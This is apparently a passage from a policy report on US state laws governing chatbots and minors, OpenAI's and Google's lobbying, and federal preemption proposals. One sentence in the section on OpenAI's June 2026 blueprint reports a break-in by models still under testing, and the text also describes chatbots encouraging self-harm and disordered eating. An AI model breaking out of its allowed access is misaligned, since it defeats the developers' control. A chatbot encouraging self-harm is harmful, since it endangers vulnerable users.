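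State laws come closest to conflicting over records of conversations about self-harm. After some serious incidents and threats, California requires a company to preserve such conversations for at least three years. Hochul said when signing New York's law that chatbots may no longer keep sensitive information about a minor's physical and mental health. If that ban covers the company's stored records as well as the chatbot's memory, no single nationwide policy could satisfy both laws. The company could still comply by preserving the records of children in California and deleting those of children in New York. A bereaved family in New York might then have much less evidence of what the chatbot wrote.

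New York also requires companies to delete age data once they have verified a user. California's rules on memory depend on whether a user is 15 or 16, so a company has to keep some record of each user's age. It could delete the identification or face scan and keep only the resulting age group, but New York's attorney general may need to clarify whether the age group counts as age data.

Connecticut's law creates a different problem for a company that wants to offer the same chatbot in every state. According to Tobey and colleagues, it forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Newsom vetoed the same approach in AB 1064. A company could take every reasonable measure that Adam's Law requires and still break Connecticut's law, because harm can remain foreseeable despite those measures. The two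 laws don't strictly conflict, since the company could exclude minors in Connecticut, but then it would no longer be offering its California product nationwide.

California is also at a disadvantage because its rules on defaults and outputs start on July 1, 2027, six months after New York's and Colorado's laws take effect. OpenAI will have to build for New York first, and a chatbot that avoids New York's 12 categories may already meet much of California's list.

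### OpenAI's appeal to New York

OpenAI wanted California and New York to have matching rules. In a March 2026 op-ed for The Mercury News, *How California can set the standard for teen AI safety*, Lehane argued that if the two states could "align on youth AI protections", companies would have clear expectations and young people across the country would have safer defaults. He wanted them to align on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, the ballot measure OpenAI had written with Common Sense Media. By then he was presenting it as legislation, and he hoped other states would replicate it.

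His precedent was the alignment of the two states' frontier safety laws, but New York took a different approach to chatbots. State senator Kristen Gonzalez developed S9051 with the state attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduces bill*. Common Sense Media, OpenAI's partner in California, was thus helping to write a competing template in New York. When the legislature passed the bill in June, Common Sense Media (2026) called it "a model for other states to follow", and in October the group's founder, Steyer, called it the strongest children's AI safety bill in the country.

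Common Sense Media may not have changed its mind. It had backed AB 1064 in 2025, and accepting a compromise in one state doesn't oblige it to accept the same one in another. Still, the result shows that OpenAI's alliance with the group has limits.

His attention to governors did not produce a match this time either. The bill passed the state Assembly unanimously (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, 2026), and Hochul, who had made reining in technology companies a main theme of her campaign, signed it a few days before the election. A governor can more easily soften a bill about catastrophic risks than one about children and suicide. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for the bill, had urged her to sign it without changes and praised it for being written by lawmakers, the attorney general and advocates, "not by the industry it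 regulates".

OpenAI has been less visible in smaller states. It did not answer The Colorado Sun's request for comment on Camacho's bill, and neither did Google or Microsoft. Axios reported that OpenAI has new policy staff for the Northeast and Southeast, which gives it more people to send to smaller states in 2027.

### Google and the bills in six states

Google backed a different set of bills. In March, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six resembled the law that Oregon had just passed, but with changes that favored companies:

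- Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could have spared Google and Meta many of the duties.
- The bills limited lawsuits by people harmed, and the most restrictive left enforcement entirely to the attorney general.
- They narrowed the circumstances in which a company had to treat someone as a minor. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty", and Arizona's applied only to minors who held an account.

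Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and one of its representatives suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. The bills' similar wording suggests that someone coordinated them, but it does not prove that Google drafted them. Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors responded when Transformer asked about the exemptions and Google's role.

Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, gave the fullest reply from the industry. Bagchi had not seen a model bill, and described Google as "consistent on what they want to see" when it discusses individual provisions with legislators. The Chamber also objected to the bills' tests for who counts as a minor, arguing that Hawaii's, for example, could force companies to verify ages or collect excessive data on users' behavior. Bagchi said that a company can't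 verify that someone is a minor without invading their privacy. The privacy concern is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why a chatbot inside another service should be exempt.

Google's federal proposals overlap with parts of these bills. Google's *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America* calls for statements that chatbots are not sentient, bans on gamified rewards, and a protocol for questions about self-harm. Colorado's law similarly bans rewarding minors with points for using a chatbot, a rule Google would have wanted whether or not it helped write the bill.

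Some parents and advocates preferred no law to these. In *When “Child Safety” Protects Big Tech Instead*, an activist who writes as slowtechrevolution describes testifying against Colorado's bill beside Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. The activist called the bill "worse than doing nothing", and Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance feared that legislators would think they had solved the problem. That fear is hard to test, but California strengthened its rules within a year of passing SB 243, so a weak law does not always prevent a stronger one.

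By August, four of the six bills had become law, in Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii and Idaho. Arizona's governor vetoed that state's bill, and Nebraska enacted a chatbot law through a different bill. Legislators had kept or improved some protections. Colorado's law makes companies estimate users' ages, so they can't avoid finding out who is a minor. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) notes that Georgia's law covers chatbots inside other platforms with no exemption. Colorado's definition is less clear, because a search engine with a chatbot attached may not "primarily" simulate human conversation.

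OpenAI and Google both want similar rules in many states, but OpenAI has pursued them more openly and accepted more duties. It put its name to a ballot measure, published its letter on Adam's Law and agreed to audits, which Google's preferred bills did not include. The companies started from similar positions on lawsuits, since OpenAI's ballot measure also left enforcement to the attorney general. OpenAI has not been fully open, though, because nobody outside the talks knows which changes to Adam's Law it sought.

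Their products may explain part of the difference. Google can put its chatbot inside search and other services, while OpenAI's main product is a chatbot that people open directly. An exemption for embedded chatbots would exempt some of ChatGPT's largest competitors but not ChatGPT. OpenAI therefore has a commercial reason to prefer California's definition, which is based on what a chatbot can do and applies wherever a company puts it.

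### The 2027 legislative sessions

No other state had enacted a version of Adam's Law by early December 2026, and most legislatures will not meet again until the new year. Gluck told Levy that states could then use either California's approach or New York's as a model. New York's bans are easier to adopt, because a legislator can introduce them without setting up a system of audits and can explain them to voters in a sentence. California's approach is more useful to legislators who doubt they can list every harmful behavior in advance, because it requires companies to look for risks themselves.

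States could also combine the two, and they have many other bills to borrow from. By November, Gluck and Fryc had counted about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. They listed Michigan's SB 760, which had passed one chamber, as still pending. It would require age assurance, restrict humanlike and emotional behavior, and let both the attorney general and private citizens sue. It would also restrict the data that companies use to train their models, which California's legislators left out of Adam's Law. It includes no risk assessments or independent audits. If it doesn't pass before the session ends in December, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in 2027.

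## What OpenAI's position means for federal preemption

Congress can override state chatbot laws, including Adam's Law. OpenAI supports several state AI laws but also wants Congress to override some of them. Under its plan, states write the rules first, then Congress copies them into a federal law that replaces the state versions. OpenAI has publicly called for this approach to frontier safety laws. It has also backed both state and federal rules on children and chatbots, but hasn't said which should prevail where they differ.

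### The June 2026 blueprint

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI's June 2, 2026 blueprint for Congress, proposes a federal framework that starts from what California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have in common. Developers would have to evaluate severe risks, publish their safety frameworks, hire an outside auditor every year, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers and secure their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Once that framework is in place, OpenAI writes, Congress should "preempt state laws that seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks".

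OpenAI could endorse SB 315 in May and ask Congress in June to replace it without contradicting itself. The endorsement helped the request, because a third state's law made it easier to describe the duties the laws share as a consensus.

The blueprint would also require more of companies than OpenAI's March 2025 proposal did. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Lehane had suggested protecting companies from state rules if they volunteered their models for federal review. The blueprint would make the federal duties mandatory. OpenAI also rejects "blanket safe harbors" from liability, having disowned the one in Illinois's SB 3444 three weeks earlier.

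But states would lose the power to fix what Congress missed. The blueprint's reporting duty covers critical incidents "involving deployed models", so it would not have covered that summer's break-in by models OpenAI was still testing. If Congress had enacted the blueprint as written, California might have had no power to close that gap, which OpenAI asked it to do in August. Lehane has since asked for notice of such break-ins during development too.

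The timing of the override is another weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that Congress can displace state laws quickly, while the federal system would take years to build. Several of the risks in the blueprint have no agreed methods of measurement, and there are no certified assessors to check companies' work. State laws could disappear before anything effective replaced them. OpenAI's condition that the framework be "in place" helps only if it means a working system, not just a signed law. The blueprint phases in the duties of CAISI, the federal testing center, but doesn't propose phasing in the override.

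CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could not block them. If it missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's staffing. Anthropic proposed a stricter system eight days later, modeled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

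### Youth protection on the other side of the line

OpenAI's blueprint lists youth protection among the areas "beyond frontier safety" in which states should keep experimenting, and Lehane repeated this in July. The company's policy agenda, published the day after the blueprint, supports preemption in the part on frontier safety but doesn't mention it in the part on youth safety, which calls for age assurance, risk assessments, parental controls and independent audits (OpenAI, 2026).

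This division of authority makes sense because a state investigator doesn't need classified information to find out whether a chatbot flirts with a 14-year-old.

Still, leaving room for state laws does not rule out a federal law that limits them. In May OpenAI endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a Senate bill aimed mainly at social media. OpenAI's newsletter, *Intelligence as a Utility*, announced the endorsement, added that children's safety "also requires AI-specific rules" and promised to work with Congress on them. On August 31, O'Leary prefaced the company's support for Adam's Law with "In the absence of federal action".

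That phrase could mean that California should fill the gap until Congress replaces the state's law, or only that California was right not to wait. Lehane used the same words in September about SB 813, a bill on independent assessors, and added that OpenAI would prefer federal rules. He did not say this about Adam's Law, but he listed both bills under a promise to support state legislation "until Congress acts", which makes them sound temporary.

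OpenAI's policy agenda contains weak evidence that the company expects states to keep some of their own rules. OpenAI wants common standards for youth safety audits so that the audits are "interoperable" across jurisdictions. A company needs interoperable audits only if more than one government keeps its own rules, although the wording could refer to other countries rather than US states.

Another clue is OpenAI's endorsement of the Senate version of KOSA, which preserves states' authority to enforce stronger protections for children, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Supports Stronger Online Protections* (2026). But KOSA is a bill about social media, so stronger state protections in that area would have little effect on a chatbot company. In *OpenAI’s KOSA Endorsement Is Regulatory Capture With A Smiley Face*, Techdirt suspected a trade in which OpenAI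 would back KOSA and senators would drop their AI bills. That is a guess about motives, and it fits poorly with OpenAI's request for AI-specific rules in the same announcement, although a company can ask for such rules and still hope for mild ones.

OpenAI hasn't answered the most important questions about a federal chatbot law: whether states could go further and whether families could sue. In its agenda, it asks for enforcement that lets "governments" assess compliance, but doesn't mention private lawsuits. It also praises the coalition behind the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, the ballot measure that left enforcement to the attorney general and set no default time limits. If Congress adopted that measure's terms and barred states from going further, OpenAI would win several points that it lost in California. OpenAI has neither asked for this nor ruled it out in anything it has published.

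### From the moratorium to the executive order

Congress has so far rejected every attempt to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect state laws on children and on performers' likenesses, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions. She then withdrew her support, and on July 1, 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

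The 99 votes to remove the provision overstate the opposition to preemption itself, since even Cruz voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed. Still, the vote shows how hard preemption is to pass when its supporters cannot reassure people worried about children.

House Republican leaders tried again that autumn. They wanted to attach preemption to the defense authorization bill, which Congress passes every year, so that members who disliked the provision would find it hard to vote no. Members of both parties objected, and the leaders gave up in early December.

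In an executive order signed on December 11, 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband funds from the states that had them. His advisers were to draft legislation for a national standard, but the draft was not to preempt lawful state rules on "child safety protections".

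That exception applies only to what the White House would ask of Congress. It does not appear in the instructions on lawsuits or funding, so the task force could sue over a state chatbot law even though the president's bill would spare it. An executive order cannot override a state statute by itself, so the government would have to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or an existing federal law. No federal suit against Adam's Law had become public by early December 2026.

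The White House's March 2026 legislative recommendations called for Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens, and to require age assurance and protections against self-harm and sexual exploitation on AI services that minors are likely to use. States could still enforce "generally applicable" laws that protect children. A ban on child sexual abuse material is generally applicable because it covers any such image, however it was made. On a strict reading, Adam's Law would not qualify because it covers only chatbots, so the recommendations would protect fewer state laws than the executive order had promised to.

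### The bills in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws "related to AI development" for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026) and write existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

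In July, Lehane called the draft "a productive step forward" and wrote that many of its provisions deserved support, but he did not say whether the override was one of them. The draft's phrase "related to AI development" differs in scope from OpenAI's phrase "the same frontier safety risks". For example, a California rule that made a company retrain its chatbot to stop encouraging eating disorders could relate to AI development, but it has nothing to do with frontier safety.

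Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate Senate bill that would require developers to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decision in court. The draft would also override state AI laws, but the senators had published no text by mid-September, so it was unclear to anyone outside the talks whether that meant laws like SB 53 or something much broader. The power to block models goes beyond OpenAI's blueprint, so OpenAI might have to accept stricter federal control than it proposed to get a single national rule. In September Lehane wrote that the company expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar"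 and wanted Congress to act before it adjourned.

Another group of bills concerns children. The House's Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act covers online services in general. In May, 44 attorneys general opposed it because it would broadly preempt state laws on harms to minors, including those on AI chatbots. The signatories included Kwame Raoul of Illinois and the attorneys general of California and of Republican states such as Alabama, Utah and Wyoming. They preferred the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA).

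House members revised the bill in June, partly to address Democrats' concerns about state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026). The attorneys general wrote their letter before those changes, so their description may not fit the version the House passed. The changes made little difference in the Senate. MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Unveil Revised Kids Safety Bill* (2026) reported that Richard Blumenthal, who wrote KOSA with Blackburn, declared the revised bill "dead in the Senate" before the House voted. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) identified the competing Senate measure as the main obstacle.

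Senators have also proposed at least four bills specifically about chatbots:

- The GUARD Act, by the Republican Josh Hawley and Blumenthal, would have barred companies from offering AI companions to minors as they introduced it in 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it unanimously in April, according to Tech Policy Press' *States Step In Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*, and IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate* reported that members of both parties had introduced a House version.
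- The SAFE KIDS Act, by the Republican John Curtis and California's Adam Schiff, would create what Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes as a comprehensive federal framework on chatbots and children.
- A bill by the Democrat Andy Kim and the Republican Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).
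- The CHATBOT Act drew an objection from the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, argued that the bill would impose the same approach to parenting on every household.

In August a Senate committee advanced four child safety proposals, some of them on chatbots, setting up a clash with the House package that several senators had called "toothless" (Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). The two chambers had still not agreed by October. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reported that Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, hoped for a post-midterm compromise that would include a minimum age for social media. In May, Cruz had told parents at a Capitol rally that he would help get KOSA signed by the end of the year, according to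 *Blackburn, Blumenthal Announce OpenAI Endorsement of Kids Online Safety Act* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026).

Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January expires, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the elections won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard. Democrats have generally been more protective of state AI laws, so a broad moratorium on those laws looks less likely in 2027. A federal law on children and chatbots looks more likely because it has sponsors in both parties. This makes it more important that OpenAI has not said whether federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed or a limit that they can't.

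### What each kind of federal law would do to Adam's Law

In autumn 2027, a chatbot might keep a 15-year-old in California talking for four hours, bring up what she wrote the week before about her weight, and encourage her to skip meals. Adam's Law would require the company to end the session after an hour, leave persistent memory off unless a parent chose otherwise, and take reasonable measures to prevent the advice about meals. If it failed to, prosecutors could seek penalties, and her family could sue if she suffered serious enough harm.

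#### An override of frontier safety rules only

If Congress adopted OpenAI's blueprint, California could no longer enforce most of SB 53, but children would keep their protections under Adam's Law. The blueprint would override state laws on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, while Adam's Law deals with harm to individual children.

The blueprint includes "misalignment" among the risks that companies must evaluate, and OpenAI uses the word for models that pursue an objective against human intent. A company might still argue that a chatbot that encourages self-harm despite its training is misaligned, and that only the federal government may regulate the problem. The argument is a stretch, and Congress could prevent it with one sentence preserving state laws on children.

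Federal preemption could also weaken audits under Adam's Law. If the new federal standards for assessors displaced AB 1405, California's law on AI auditors, Adam's Law would still require an independent audit, but the state would lose its rules defining independence.

#### A general moratorium

A ten-year moratorium like the one the House passed in 2025 would block nearly all of Adam's Law, because the law regulates AI systems directly. If Congress enacted one before July 1, 2027, most of the law's duties would be blocked before they took effect.

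Her family could probably still sue for negligence or a defective product, as the Raines have done, because the House text spared generally applicable laws. They could have more trouble using a breach of Adam's Law as evidence of negligence. Their right to sue under Adam's Law itself would be uncertain. Under the House text, states could not "enforce" AI laws. The family could argue that a private lawsuit is not enforcement by the state, and the company would answer that a California court is part of the state.

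#### A moratorium with a child safety exception

The effect of federal preemption on California's laws would depend on how any exception is worded. An exception for "child safety protections", the phrase in the executive order, would probably save all of Adam's Law. A company might object that the law's age checks also burden adults, but it would be hard to protect children without finding out which users are children. SB 243's suicide protocol would be more likely to be preempted because it protects users of every age. California might then be able to require a crisis referral for a 17-year-old but not for an 18-year-old.

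The 2025 compromise between Blackburn and Cruz had a narrower exception, which preserved child safety laws only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Companies could have used that condition to challenge one rule after another. The duty to prevent encouragement of disordered eating would probably have survived. Two-hour limits and independent audits cost companies more, so a judge might have had to decide how much cost was too much. Even if California had won every case, the rules could have been in doubt for years.

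An exception only for generally applicable laws, as in the White House's March recommendations, would help Adam's Law least.

#### A federal chatbot law

Suppose Congress required chatbots to remind users every hour to take a break, let parents turn a chatbot's memory on or off, banned chatbots from encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, and let only public officials enforce these rules.

If this law set only a minimum standard, the girl in Fresno would keep her current protections, and her chatbot would still have to stop after an hour. A girl in a state with no chatbot law would gain a good deal of protection, and her legislature could add more later.

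If the same federal law were a ceiling, it would help the second girl just as much but take protections from the first, in Fresno. Her chatbot could remind her to take a break and then keep talking with her for three more hours. The chatbot's memory would stay on unless a parent found the setting and turned it off. Her family could no longer sue under Adam's Law, and federal audits would replace California's only if Congress required them.

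The effect of a federal ceiling would also depend on its wording. Congress could override only state rules that conflict with the federal ones, which would keep California's audit requirement in place because the hypothetical federal law doesn't address audits. Or it could override every state law "relating to" chatbots and minors. Courts have often read that phrase broadly, so without an exception for ordinary injury claims, it might also block lawsuits like the Raines'.

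A federal law that overrides state laws can also be stricter than California's. If Congress banned AI companions for minors, as the original GUARD Act would have, and defined them broadly enough to cover ChatGPT, OpenAI would lose teenage users whom Adam's Law lets it keep. OpenAI therefore has reason to consider what a federal chatbot law would contain before asking for one that overrides the states.

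### Section 230, children's privacy law and the courts

Companies don't have to wait for Congress, because federal law already limits what states can do. The best-known limit is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It protects an online service from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and overrides state laws that impose liability inconsistent with that protection. So a person defamed in a Facebook post can usually sue the author but not Facebook.

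Section 230 is a weak defense for the conversations that Adam's Law is mainly about, though few courts have ruled on the point. It doesn't protect a company for content that the company helped to create, and a chatbot mostly writes its own replies. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it does not cover generative AI. A company could argue that its model only rearranges material from its training data in response to a user's question, but that describes a search engine's list of links much better than it describes a message telling a lonely teenager that nobody else understands her.

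It could matter more when a chatbot quotes a harmful web page word for word, because the company could argue that someone else provided the information. The rules on time limits, notifications and memory are safer from this defense because they regulate how the product works. In 2021 the federal appeals court that covers California allowed parents to sue Snap over a speed filter in its app because their claim concerned the company's own design and did not depend on anything users had posted.

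The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires parental consent before many online services collect personal information from children under 13. It overrides state laws that impose inconsistent liability for the same activities. The same appeals court ruled in 2022 that states may still enforce laws consistent with it. Most of Adam's Law should be consistent with COPPA, which does not regulate data about users aged 13 to 17.

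Adam's Law may conflict with federal privacy rules in at least one situation, involving younger children. The federal rules let a parent direct a service to delete a child's information. If the parent of an 11-year-old demanded deletion of conversations about self-harm that Adam's Law requires the company to preserve, the company could not comply with both. Because section 21818 does not require operators to violate federal law, the state duty to preserve the conversations would probably not apply in that case but would remain in force in others.

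The First Amendment may be a more serious threat than either statute. Trade groups had already invoked it against AB 1064. A two-hour daily limit restricts lawful conversations along with harmful ones, though California could answer that parents can change the limit. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI declined to rule at that early stage that a chatbot's output is protected speech, but that decision does not bind courts in California.

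The Justice Department's task force could also argue that California is regulating commerce in other states. But in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected such a challenge to California's rules on pork, even though they affected farmers across the country. Adam's Law applies to chatbots available to users in California, and a company can give those users different settings.

OpenAI would look foolish suing to strike down a law that it had urged Newsom to sign, but the law could be challenged without such a suit. NetChoice, a trade group, has repeatedly challenged California's internet laws on its members' behalf. OpenAI could also raise any of these defenses if a family or prosecutor sued it under Adam's Law, because endorsing a law does not waive the right to argue that part of it is invalid.

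### One national rule or fifty

The best argument for a federal chatbot law is that a child's safety should not depend on where she lives, and some states have no chatbot law. That argument supports a federal minimum standard, but it gives Congress no reason to stop California from setting a stricter one.

Companies have a better case for a federal ceiling where state laws conflict. California's and New York's laws, for example, may conflict over records of conversations about self-harm, and a startup can't easily hire lawyers in every state to work out which rule applies. But Congress could solve that problem with a single rule on records and leave time limits and lawsuits to the states.

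There is also a democratic objection to relying on large states. If companies apply California's rules everywhere, California's legislators decide how a chatbot may speak to a child in Tennessee, whose parents cannot vote for them. Blackburn and Lehane would presumably both prefer Congress to decide. The objection is stronger against reverse federalism for frontier models than against Adam's Law, since companies can limit many of the law's default settings to California.

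Defenders of state authority mainly argue that states act faster than Congress. California replaced much of SB 243 within a year of enacting it. Congress limited COPPA to children under 13 in 1998 and has not raised the age since. Blackburn and Blumenthal first introduced KOSA in 2022 and were still looking for enough votes in 2026. If Congress bars states from setting stricter chatbot rules than its own and takes as long to revise those rules, they will describe products that no longer exist. A time limit like the three years in the Obernolte and Trahan draft would reduce that danger, because preemption would expire unless Congress renewed it.

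States can also make mistakes quickly. Adam's Law, for example, has a six-month gap in its protections for known minors. But a bad state law harms only one state, and other legislatures can see the results before they copy it. A bad federal ceiling stops every state from trying a stricter law, so there are no better results to compare it with.

The attorneys general care most about enforcement. They already investigate and sue technology companies over harm to children, and their letter warned that the KIDS Act would shield those companies from accountability. They also have their own interest in opposing preemption, which would take cases and authority away from their offices. Still, the wide agreement among attorneys general from both parties suggests that the dispute is about more than California's politics.

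Parents who campaign on online safety have concentrated on KOSA. Many of them want a federal law as much as OpenAI does, but they differ from the industry on what that law should leave to the states. Common Sense Media, OpenAI's partner on the ballot measure, campaigned against the 2025 moratorium. The Electronic Frontier Foundation has opposed both a California social media bill and a federal chatbot bill because it objects to what governments, state or federal, demand of families and users.

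AI companies also disagree about federal preemption. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium in 2025 and asked for a federal transparency standard. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) found that Google was trying to shape the rules in state legislatures while pushing for loopholes. Google has less need for a federal override if it can get exemptions for its main products state by state.

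OpenAI's stated positions are closer to those of the attorneys general than its 2025 lobbying suggests. It wants federal frontier safety rules that states can't exceed, but it endorsed a federal minimum for social media that states can exceed, and it supports Adam's Law, California's law on chatbots. The next Congress may force it to take a clearer position. If a federal chatbot bill reaches a committee with a clause barring stricter state laws, OpenAI will have to decide whether to defend Adam's Law or accept a federal standard that is easier to meet.
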